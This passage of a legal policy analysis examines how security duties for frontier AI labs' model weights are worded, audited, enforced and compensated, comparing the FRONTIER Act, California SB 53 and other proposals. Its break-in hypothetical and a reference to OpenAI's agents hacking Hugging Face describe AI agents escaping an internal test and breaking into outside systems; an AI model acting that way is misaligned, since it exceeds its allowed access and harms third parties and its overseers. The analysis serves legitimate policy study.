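Overspending also depends on whether courts can recognise good security. If judges found fault after half of all breaches, whatever the lab had spent, the lab would spend $20 million even if every breach led to a case. Spending more would make a breach less likely but would not improve the lab's chances in court.

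Calfee and Craswell express the balance in a formula. They measure carelessness as x, the expected harm to others as L(x), and the chance that a court holds the firm liable as F(x). At the level of carelessness that is best for society, x*, a slight increase in carelessness changes the firm's expected profit by:

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

The marks after L and F denote how fast harm and the chance of liability rise with carelessness. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm the firm expects not to pay for, and the part after it is the cost of a higher chance of paying for all the harm. The firm takes too little care if the result is positive and too much if it is negative.

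The usual remedy for weak enforcement is to raise damages, for example by multiplying them by five if only one breach in five leads to a case. Calfee and Craswell found that this can overcorrect when the standard is uncertain. In the example, fivefold damages under the vague standard would push the lab's spending back up to $40 million, while fourfold damages would produce the right amount, $30 million. A legislature would have great difficulty knowing which multiplier to choose. The choice would matter much less under the clear rule, because any multiplier above about 1.7 would work.

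The example also assumes that the lab can pay whatever it owes. A lab that would go bankrupt after a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one, however clear the rule is.

Other theoretical work suggests that many firms would welcome more clarity. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that a firm gains nothing when its efforts exceed the legal standard by a wide margin, but suffers when they fall short. According to their 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, uncertainty harms firms when regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations. They think this explains why large companies lobby for clear rules and accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in a Yale law journal, argues that firms tend to comply more closely when the law is less uncertain, and that the market for legal advice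 reduces compliance over time.

### How firms have responded

There is little direct evidence on whether firms secure their systems better under vague duties or clear ones. The closest studies come from related areas of law, and most cannot separate the effect of vague wording from that of weak enforcement.

Box-ticking is common under both vague and precise laws. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination without fully explaining what employers had to do. Many set up special offices and written procedures, which were visible signs of compliance whether or not they changed whom the employer hired. A cybersecurity expert warned Mitch and colleagues that precise rules can produce the same habit. Under a precise rule, though, the regulator at least decides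 which measures firms have to show.

HIPAA requires health organisations to analyse the risks to patients' data but largely leaves the method to them. When HHS audited compliance in 2016 and 2017, only 14% of the health-care providers and insurers it checked on this point were substantially meeting the duty. The law had been in force for more than a decade by then, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the low rate.

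Fear of liability can also make firms learn less from their mistakes. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyber incidents for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often run the response to a breach and may tell investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations, in case an opponent obtains it in a lawsuit. A vague standard makes such reports riskier for the firm, because any recommendation it had not followed could become evidence that its security was unreasonable. The European rule on proof creates the opposite incentive, since a firm without records would struggle to show that its measures were appropriate.

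Firms also under-report attacks. American companies have long had to judge whether an attack was "material" enough to tell investors about. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, found that share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders revealed an attack that a company had withheld, but by only 0.7% for attacks that companies disclosed themselves. This suggests that companies were hiding the more serious attacks. Managers would want to hide bad news under any rule, but a vague threshold gives them an excuse. An AI law that requires reports only of incidents that "materially" raise catastrophic risk gives labs the same excuse.

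Uncertainty is hardest on small firms, because they can't easily afford lawyers to interpret the law or fight a regulator. LabMD had already stopped operating when it won its case, and Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Overturns FTC LabMD Order* reports that people usually blame the closure on the cost of defending itself. However, Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements can also keep small firms out of a market. For frontier AI, most of the small firms at risk would be suppliers, such as testing companies whose contracts require them to help a lab stay "reasonably" secure.

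Insurers need to know what their customers could owe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, urges governments to reduce legal uncertainty and recognise effective private standards.

### The case for leaving the standard open

Congress deliberately chose vague wording for the FTC. The Third Circuit recounts that in 1914 a Senate committee considered listing every unfair business practice. It decided there were too many, and that businesses could invent others after Congress had written 20 into the law. Cybersecurity has the same problem, because attackers look for gaps in the defences.

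Precise rules can also become outdated. The FTC's 2013 complaint against LabMD criticised the company for, among other things, not making employees change their passwords periodically. Four years later the US standards agency NIST advised organisations to stop requiring this, partly because people tend to respond by choosing weaker passwords. If Congress had required periodic changes by statute in 2013, firms might still be making them. A judge applying a "reasonable" standard could take the new advice into account.

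Vague wording is also harder to game. Power companies can split up their control systems to stay below a fixed threshold, but a firm can't easily design its network around a word like "reasonable". In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at leading American companies. Several said the FTC's open-ended powers made their companies look beyond the letter of the rules, because they couldn't be sure what the agency would object to next. These companies had strong reputations for privacy, so others may have reacted differently.

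An open standard, like an outcome-based rule, adjusts to differences between firms, so a court could expect more isolation from a lab that owns its data centres than from one that rents them.

Supporters of open standards expect guidance and court decisions to fill the gaps. This partly happened in *Wyndham*, where the FTC had warned in its guide against many of the company's alleged practices. The FTC's earlier complaints also helped, because every allegation in the one against the payment processor CardSystems closely matched one in Wyndham's case. But the judges admitted that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read such complaints, and they agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's settlements gave little guidance on what the law required.

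Court decisions would probably accumulate even more slowly for AI labs. The FTC can bring cases against thousands of companies, yet the vast majority of its cybersecurity cases up to 2015 ended in settlement. A law that covers perhaps a dozen developers might produce one contested judgment in ten years, and the systems at issue might no longer exist by then. Official guidance would therefore have to provide nearly all the detail about what the law requires, and it can become outdated if nobody has to revise it, as the guidance for chemical plants did.

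### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026 US senators discussed a bill that would have relied on such an open standard. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that the proposal would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. The talks involved the majority leader John Thune and the committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

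Three days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* added that the commerce secretary could demand evidence that developers were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". President Trump said existing powers were adequate.

Besides the problem of clarity, the talks faced disputes over how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September, the negotiations had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

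The idea may well return in the next Congress, and it has advantages. A duty of care would not need amending each time a new kind of attack appeared, and after *Wyndham* it would probably give fair notice, at least in cases of obvious neglect. The secretary's power to demand evidence would place much of the burden on the developer, as the European court did. Auditors could also find weak security before a theft. Such audits may matter more than the exact wording of the duty, because many thefts of model weights would go unnoticed, and a lab that expects to escape a lawsuit has little reason to spend more on security under any standard.

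A developer that wanted to comply would not know whether "reasonable" security meant stopping criminals or foreign intelligence services. *LabMD* suggests that if the secretary found the developer's security inadequate, an enforceable order would have to name the missing measures. A dispute over a blocked model could leave a federal judge to choose between two experts while the developer lost revenue.

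The duty as Reuters described it might not cover theft, since it concerned the design of products and the harm they cause. A developer could argue that its network is not a product, and that a model stolen before release never became one. If the same bill overrode state laws, it could replace California's explicit duty to address the security of model weights with a general duty that a court might read as excluding weights.

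Congress could keep the flexible duty of reasonable care and still tell labs where to start. The bill could expressly apply that duty to the security of model weights, list the factors a court must weigh, as the GDPR does, and require a few basic measures such as encryption and multifactor authentication. It could also make the Commerce Department publish guidance every year on the attackers labs should be able to stop. Courts would then have to interpret "reasonable" mainly for new attacks and weaknesses the guidance had missed.

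## How compliance is checked and penalties are set

A lab could publish a sound security plan and then let its security weaken. Officials would have to discover the lapse, prove it and make the lab correct it, preferably before a thief could exploit it. Mitch and colleagues set out a full sequence of steps for this in their hypothetical SAFE-AI plan. The table compares their plan with the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act and with California's SB 53.

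| Step | SAFE-AI plan | FRONTIER Act (July text) | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Each model, with a self-assessment | Each large developer, every year | None |
| Security plan | A regulator reviews and approves it | The developer publishes it | The developer publishes it |
| Outside check | Audits, inspections and government penetration tests | Yearly audit, plus an IVO for the largest developers | None required |
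| Incident report | Required, along with quarterly risk reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Corrective order | Corrective action plan | Court injunction | None in the act |
| Fine | Graduated | Up to $1m per violation per day | Up to $1m per violation |
| Suspension | Yes | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk | None in the act |

SB 53 does not require labs to undergo penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) or use an independent verification organisation (IVO). California's attorney general, the only official who can seek a penalty under the act, therefore depends on incident reports, whistleblowers and the press to learn that a lab has broken its own plan.

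Registration under the FRONTIER Act would mostly show the government who owns each lab. A large developer would have to file a yearly statement listing its offices, three contacts and, if it is a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The statement could reveal a worrying foreign investor, but it doesn't cover security. The bill also gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security no grounds to reject a complete statement, so registration would not work as a licence.

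### What outside checks have found in other industries

American health organisations assessed their own security for years before anyone audited many of them. HIPAA's security rule took effect for most of them in 2005. In a pilot programme that ended in 2012, HHS audited 115 organisations and found problems at all but 13. About two-thirds had no complete and accurate risk assessment. In the audits of 2016 and 2017, 14% complied with the risk analysis requirement, which suggests little improvement. The later auditors relied on documents the organisations sent in, so some of the failures may have been poor record-keeping.

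The audits also covered only eight of HIPAA's 180 requirements, the HHS inspector general reported in 2024. Two of the eight concerned administrative security, and none concerned physical or technical safeguards such as locks and encryption. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of HHS investigators fell by 30%, while hospitals moved far more of their records onto computers.

For years, Pentagon contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information promised in their contracts to meet a federal security standard, and the Pentagon rarely checked whether they did. In 2019 its inspector general examined nine contractors and found basic failings, including missing multifactor authentication, weak passwords and known flaws left unfixed. The sample was small, but the audit also found that the Pentagon didn't know how much of its information contractors held. In November 2025 the Pentagon began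 phasing in a certification programme that requires outside assessments for more sensitive work.

Outside checks can also fail. Businesses that take card payments online often have to pass regular scans by a company that the card industry has approved. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) built a test shop with 35 known flaws and hired six approved companies to scan it. Five certified the shop while it still had serious flaws that should have disqualified it. The researchers then ran a light scan of 1,203 real shopping sites, and 86% had at least one disqualifying flaw.

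An auditor who only reads a lab's policies would probably miss faults that a penetration test can reveal, because a tester who gets in has found a weakness however good the policies are. The SAFE-AI plan includes penetration tests by the government, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require any.

### The yearly audit

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would report each year whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework. Cybersecurity is one of nine topics in that framework, so an auditor with limited time might give it little attention.

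Auditors who check only a sample can easily miss infrequent failures. Suppose a lab promises to cancel departing employees' access within 24 hours, but misses that deadline for ten of the 200 people who leave in a year. An auditor who checks 20 departures at random has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the ten. If the lab keeps good logs, the auditor could check all 200 with a short program, and the Under Secretary could require a full check like this for any promise with a number in it.

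The bill gives the auditor access to staff, systems and unredacted records. But to protect the developer's secrets, it lets the developer forbid copying and restrict note-taking. An auditor who can't write down what a server log contains will struggle to document a violation. Letting auditors take notes that stay in the building would protect the secrets nearly as well.

The bill also weakens enforcement by giving the Attorney General, who would have to bring any federal penalty case, access only to a redacted copy of the yearly audit. The developer makes the redactions and may remove information to protect its cybersecurity. That information could include the evidence of a security violation. The Under Secretary appears to get the full text under a separate clause but can't sue. Congress could give both officials the full report, as the bill already does for the IVO's assessments.

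### The half-yearly assessment

A very large developer's IVO would judge the framework itself and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on them. The developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion within 30 days of the original report.

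The bill also provides for checks between scheduled reports. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a theft. If an IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. It would have at most 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to a failure that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The penalty clause contains another faulty reference. It lists subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and which no developer could violate, but omits subsection (l), which requires developers to keep assessment records for five years. Read literally, the clause sets no penalty for destroying those records.

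The first assessment report might not arrive until more than two years after the bill became law. If it became law on 1 March 2027, for example, the rules for licensing IVOs would be due by 28 August. If the Under Secretary then licensed the first IVO in December, very large developers would have until December 2028 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until June 2029. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, the duty to hire one would never begin. The White House is moving faster with its voluntary programme, and has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues.

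### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

Both kinds of assessor would depend on the developer for their fees. An auditor who wrote a harsh report could lose next year's contract, even if nobody mentioned the connection.

Good experimental evidence on third-party auditing comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors under this system reported excessive particulate pollution at 7% of plants, while independent retests found it at 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and retested some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution.

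The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each of them mattered. Retesting smoke from a chimney is also easier than retesting a lab's security. Still, the original problem looks much like the one a paid auditor of AI labs would face.

The FRONTIER Act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. It doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor it found too strict. IVOs would face further rules on conflicts of interest and could lose their licences for poor work. But with only about five very large developers, an IVO with two clients could lose half its income if one left. It would be safer for the Under Secretary to assign assessors and pay them from a fee on developers. The bill already creates a fee, but only to cover the cost of registration.

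Independent testers would not be enough if a developer could ignore their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", Broadband Breakfast reports. The usual way to force a change under the FRONTIER Act is for the Attorney General to sue for an injunction. After *LabMD*, that injunction should name specific measures.

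### Government evaluators and licences

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. This would remove the problem of who pays the evaluators and give the government its own experts, who could notice when a lab's practice differs from its paperwork. Common Dreams reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed evaluators with "employee-like access", though he describes them as independent. Either arrangement adds people whom a spy could recruit or impersonate, so evaluators would need the same vetting and monitoring as staff.

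Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement formalises the Trump administration's current practice and that the bill relies on IVOs for testing. Licensing reverses the usual burden because the developer loses money while it waits for approval, which gives it a strong reason to produce evidence quickly.

However, approval before release, like a capability test, comes too late to prevent theft during training. The SAFE AI Act's tests come somewhat earlier because they cover internal use, but they also need a working model. Either bill would protect weights better if it required a security inspection before a large training run begins.

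Rep. Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews, according to MeriTalk, but government testers have capacity problems too. His American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This would prevent a slow agency from blocking a model indefinitely, but an overworked one would approve models by default.

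### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's 15 days. New York's RAISE Act also allows 72 hours, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days, as Broadband Breakfast reports. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as a theft of weights, and two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. California and the FRONTIER Act both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are at immediate risk.

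OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about the Hugging Face break-in on 19 July 2026. If the incident was reportable and the reporting period began that day, a report would have been due on 22 July under the FRONTIER Act and on 3 August under SB 53. A thief can copy a two-terabyte file in hours, so a report filed even by the earlier deadline would rarely help stop a theft. The report could help other labs check for the same intruder if the government warned them. The FRONTIER Act bill would require the Under Secretary to review each report but wouldn't require any warning.

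The FRONTIER Act's reporting deadline runs only from a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, so a developer with no monitoring might never trigger it. A reporting deadline therefore needs to be paired with a separate duty to monitor.

Three days is too short for a full investigation, but the bill sensibly limits the first report to the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the Under Secretary requires by regulation. The developer can amend the report later.

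### Whether the new federal office could do its work

The FRONTIER Act creates the post of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary. Unlike the June draft, the bill authorises no money and no special power to hire technical experts. Within 180 days of enactment, the new office would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for IVOs and criteria for when a modification counts as significant, and set up two confidential reporting systems.

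The routine workload after that would be modest. Suppose there are ten large developers, of which five are very large. Each year they and their assessors would produce about:

- 40 quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use
- 10 IVO reports and 10 responses to them
- 10 audits, 10 frameworks and 10 registration statements

That comes to 90 documents, plus incident reports, and a few dozen capable people could read everything the AI office received. HHS oversees hundreds of thousands of organisations, so the comparison with its shrinking staff is only partly fair.

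The office's main difficulty would be hiring, because people who can judge a frontier lab's security can earn far more at a lab. Without enough of them, the office would have to accept whatever the assessors told it. The office would also have to persuade the Justice Department, or a state attorney general who had opted in, to bring each penalty case. Congress could fix much of this with a budget, higher pay for specialists and authority for the office to impose penalties itself, subject to appeal.

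### What a 90-day failure would cost

Suppose a lab promises to encrypt every stored copy of its weights but leaves one server unencrypted for 90 days, and nobody steals anything. The table gives the maximum penalty under each law for a company with $1 billion in yearly revenue and for one with $20 billion, assuming the law treats the lapse as a single first violation.

| Law or proposal | Maximum | Revenue of $1bn | Revenue of $20bn |
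|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1m per violation | $1m | $1m |
| FRONTIER Act | $1m per violation per day | $90m | $90m |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed) | $1m a day | $90m | $90m |
| SAFE-AI plan (illustrative) | $10m plus $5m a day, up to 2% of revenue | $20m | $400m |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $30m | $600m |

RAISE Act 2.0, a New York bill, would raise the fine for later violations to $3 million a day, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The bill would also require yearly outside audits and require a senior officer to certify the company's filings.

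In an earlier example, better access controls cost a lab $20 million a year, or about $5 million for 90 days. A lab that went without them would save more than SB 53's maximum fine, so it would save money overall even if California was certain to catch it. Under the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty, the lab would expect to lose money if the chance of a penalty exceeded about 5.5%. Courts may impose less than the maximum, which would raise that threshold.

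Flat daily fines take a much larger share of the smaller company's revenue. The FRONTIER Act's $90 million is 9% of the smaller company's revenue but less than half a percent of the larger company's. The European and SAFE-AI formulas avoid this by tying the maximum fine to revenue, although a lab with wealthy investors and few customers would then face a low maximum. The EU rule helps a little by setting the maximum at no less than €15 million. Basing the maximum on AI spending would work better for such labs, and the FRONTIER Act already requires developers to calculate that spending.

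A less obvious weakness of the SAFE-AI formula is that the smaller company would reach its $20 million cap after two days ($10 million plus $5 million a day). It would then pay nothing extra for leaving the server unencrypted, while the larger company's penalty would keep growing for 78 days. A cap on the total is reasonable protection against ruin, but a lower daily charge for smaller companies would keep financial pressure on them for longer.

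The penalty may depend as much on the number of violations as on the number of days. The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so if the lab left three servers unencrypted, the government could argue for three violations and seek $270 million. The penalty for failing to register is only $10,000 a day, or $900,000 over the same 90 days, and a very large developer might rather pay that than reveal its owners.

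Daily fines can also discourage a lab from reporting an old failure. A lab that discovers a failure 90 days after it began may already owe $90 million, and could have to pay if it tells an auditor. A discount for prompt disclosure would give the lab a reason to report the failure, while labs that hid the problem would still face the higher fine.

### Enforcement under the laws in force

Under SB 53, the size of a fine depends on the severity of the violation, but the attorney general still has to decide what counts as severe. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must publish yearly summaries of the incidents developers report. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may reveal little about how any one lab behaved. California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out, so other governments have reason to watch them.

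The European Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. According to Hardwareluxx, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after the summer's break-ins. Such a request is an early step, and the AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. A provider that refuses to supply information or access can be fined on the same scale as one that breaks the security duty.

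### Suspending a model

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would start as a provisional order, taking effect at once and lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after that to decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Disobeying either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully did so could go to prison for up to ten years.

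Courts could generally review only final orders, so a developer might lose 45 days of business to a mistaken order. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That would protect developers, including Anthropic, from hasty officials, but it could delay action by days in an emergency. A fair compromise would be to allow a provisional order for a week while a judge reviews it.

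The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security issue emergency shutdown orders, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying one. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal agency to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could receive a shutdown order from one department and argue that only the other had the power to issue it.

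A suspension for imminent catastrophe is also a poor remedy for weak security. An unencrypted server can go months without being attacked, so the danger is hard to call imminent. Nuclear regulators have intervened earlier. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although no accident had occurred.

Switching off a model leaves its weights on the same server. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers "development, deployment, or internal use" but not storage, although the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes storage. A lab that had stopped using a model could therefore argue that emergency orders don't apply to the stored copy. Congress could add "storage" to the emergency power and let the Secretary order a lab to move exposed weights offline. This would protect the weights while customers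 kept using another, properly secured copy.

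## Who pays when security fails

Even a large civil penalty doesn't compensate the people harmed by an insecure lab. They have to sue or claim on their own insurance. Whether they recover anything depends on who did the damage and what kind of loss they suffered, as two hypothetical cases illustrate.

In the hospital case, criminals copy a lab's model weights using the password of an employee who left three weeks earlier. They remove the model's safeguards and use it to break into a hospital group's network. Three patients die, and the group loses $100 million to repairs and cancelled treatment. Nearby pharmacies lose customers while the hospitals are closed.

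In the break-in case, an agent in a lab's internal test gets online and hacks an outside software company, much as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. It copies some customers' data. Nobody is hurt, but the company spends $5 million investigating the intrusion and rebuilding its servers.

### Negligence and the thief's crime

To win a negligence claim in an American court, a claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a kind of harm for which the law awards damages. Breach would be easy to prove in the hospital case, because cancelling a password costs almost nothing, so the lab plainly fails the Hand formula. The lab would argue that the criminals were responsible for the patients' deaths.

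Another person's crime can break the legal link between carelessness and harm. The link usually holds if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless, but judges apply this rule unevenly. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held a truck's owner liable after a driver left it unattended with the key in the ignition and a thief ran someone over. California's Supreme Court excused a car owner in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954) because she had no reason to expect that a thief would drive badly. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court held that a construction firm could be liable for leaving a bulldozer unlocked, after intruders started it and couldn't stop it.

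A frontier model is more like the bulldozer than the car, because it can do unusual damage and anyone who goes to the trouble of stealing one probably plans to misuse it. But a planned attack is a less direct result of the lab's mistake than a joyride is of the builder's. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued companies that made ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser in the bomb. The Tenth Circuit held in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) that the bombers' crime broke the causal link between the companies' conduct and the victims' injuries.

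The lab is in a weaker position than the fertiliser makers were. A lab whose published framework treats theft as a route to cyberattacks would struggle to convince a jury that it couldn't have foreseen such an attack.

### Financial loss and missing evidence

Courts generally refuse damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. After a gas leak near Los Angeles lasted nearly four months and drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued over lost trade. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. The pharmacies in the hospital case would lose for the same reason.

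The patients' families have the strongest claims because they are suing over deaths. The hospital group's claims fall in between. It can recover for ruined equipment and the resulting lost income, but courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property.

Data-breach law offers a partial exception. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves took the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania health system and used some of it to file false tax returns. The state's highest court let the employees sue for their financial losses and held that the thieves' crime did not remove the employer's duty. However, the employer had collected their data as a condition of their jobs, and an AI lab has no such relationship with a hospital it has never dealt with.

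Claimants also have to connect the harm to the stolen copy. Investigators can rarely tell from a cyberattack which model helped to plan it, and the thieves may have sold copies to others. Even if investigators find the weights on the attackers' servers, the lab can argue that a free open-weight model would have been just as useful to the attackers, in which case the theft arguably made no difference.

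Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug decades earlier could not tell which company had made it. California's Supreme Court let them recover from the makers in proportion to market share. That worked because the makers had sold the same drug. Dividing the cost of a hospital attack among every AI lab would be unfair when only one had its weights stolen. Under a better rule, once the claimant proves that the attackers had the stolen model, the court would presume that it contributed to the attack unless the lab shows otherwise.

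The break-in case has no thief, which makes causation much easier to prove. The lab ran the agent, and any earlier escapes in training would help show that the lab should have expected another. But much of the company's $5 million is the cost of investigation, which a court could treat as purely financial loss. Customers whose data the agent copied may have no federal claim unless somebody misuses it. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm alone does not entitle a person to damages.

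The company would have an easier case if a human employee of the lab had done the hacking as part of the job, because employers are generally liable for such wrongs even if they weren't careless themselves. American law treats a program as a tool, so the company has to prove that the lab itself was careless.

### Breaking an AI security statute

In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself, or at least creates a presumption of it. The claimant must belong to the group that the statute protects and must have suffered the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had broken a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and waves washed the claimant's sheep overboard. The claimant lost because the rule was meant to prevent disease.

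California's SB 53 raises the same difficulty. The lab could argue that a hospital attack with three deaths falls far below the act's threshold for catastrophic risk and is therefore outside the act's purpose. The families could answer that the duty on model weights is meant to prevent theft, and the weights were stolen.

When a lab writes its own security plan, a judge may hesitate to treat the plan's promises as a legal standard of care. If the lab promised to cancel old passwords within 24 hours and didn't, the promise would still be useful evidence of what the lab considered reasonable. A vaguer plan would give the families suing the lab less evidence, so the threat of lawsuits adds to the incentive to write vague plans.

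None of the three main American texts gives victims their own claim against a developer.

| Text | Can victims sue the developer under it? | Is compliance a defence to other lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, only the attorney general can seek penalties | No such defence in the act |
| New York RAISE Act | No, it rules out private lawsuits | No such defence in the act |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | No | No such defence in the bill |

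Leaving out developer liability was partly a political choice. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the California and New York bills had dropped it, and that it had been one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047. Ordinary negligence law fills some of the gap. Complying with a statute is evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, but it is rarely conclusive because courts usually treat safety statutes as minimum standards.

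The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, preserves state laws that do not "target" AI developers, so ordinary negligence law would still apply. A state law that does target them, such as a special liability act, would not be protected by that provision. It might still remain in force, because the bill overrides state rules only on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, not on damages.

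### Products, dangerous activities and contracts

Product liability would spare victims from proving carelessness in some cases. A seller is generally liable for a manufacturing flaw even if the seller was careful, but a design claim usually requires proof that a safer design was feasible. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot app to proceed.

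The doctrine is hard to apply to stolen weights. It covers products a company puts on the market, and the lab never supplied the thieves' copy to anyone. The flaw was also in the lab's password system, not in the model. A research agent that the lab uses only internally isn't on the market either, so the hacked company would also struggle to use the doctrine against the lab.

Courts impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness or a defect, on a few activities that stay highly dangerous even when done carefully. The closest precedent for a stolen model is *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978). Thieves broke into an explosives storehouse near Anchorage and blew it up to hide what they had taken, damaging buildings up to two miles away. Alaska's Supreme Court held the company that ran the storehouse liable even though the thieves had set off the explosion deliberately.

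If a court treated model weights like explosives, the lab would lose most of its defences. Few judges are likely to do that soon. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), the Seventh Circuit refused to impose strict liability for shipping a toxic, flammable chemical by rail, because ordinary care could have prevented the spill. A lab that failed to cancel a password could likewise argue that ordinary care could have prevented the breach.

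Contracts help only the people who sign them. A lab's customer can sue over a broken promise about security without proving carelessness, and recover purely financial losses if the contract allows. But the lab usually writes the contract. One large provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a term can move a loss from the lab to its customer, but a hospital that never agreed to it can still sue both.

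### Federal proposals on damages

The SAFE AI draft would go furthest, by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this regime "ambitious". When Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the bill's outline in November, it mentioned civil penalties and emergency powers but not damages.

That principle fits the break-in case well. The lab wanted its agent to hack a test system, not an outside company, so the break-in was unintended. If liability doesn't depend on fault, the hacked company would not need to show what the lab did wrong.

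In the hospital case, the outcome depends on whose intention counts. The criminals wanted the model to attack the hospital, and it did. If "unintended" means unintended by whoever is running the model, the developer owes nothing under the draft. If it means unintended by the developer, the developer could be liable for almost everything thieves do with a stolen copy, and perhaps for ordinary customers' crimes too. Congress could avoid both results with a separate clause making a developer liable for harm done with weights it failed to secure to a specified level.

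The draft also needs a clear rule on which financial losses a plaintiff can recover. If Congress created a new right to sue without one, a court might apply the traditional limits, and the hacked company could still be unable to recover most of its $5 million.

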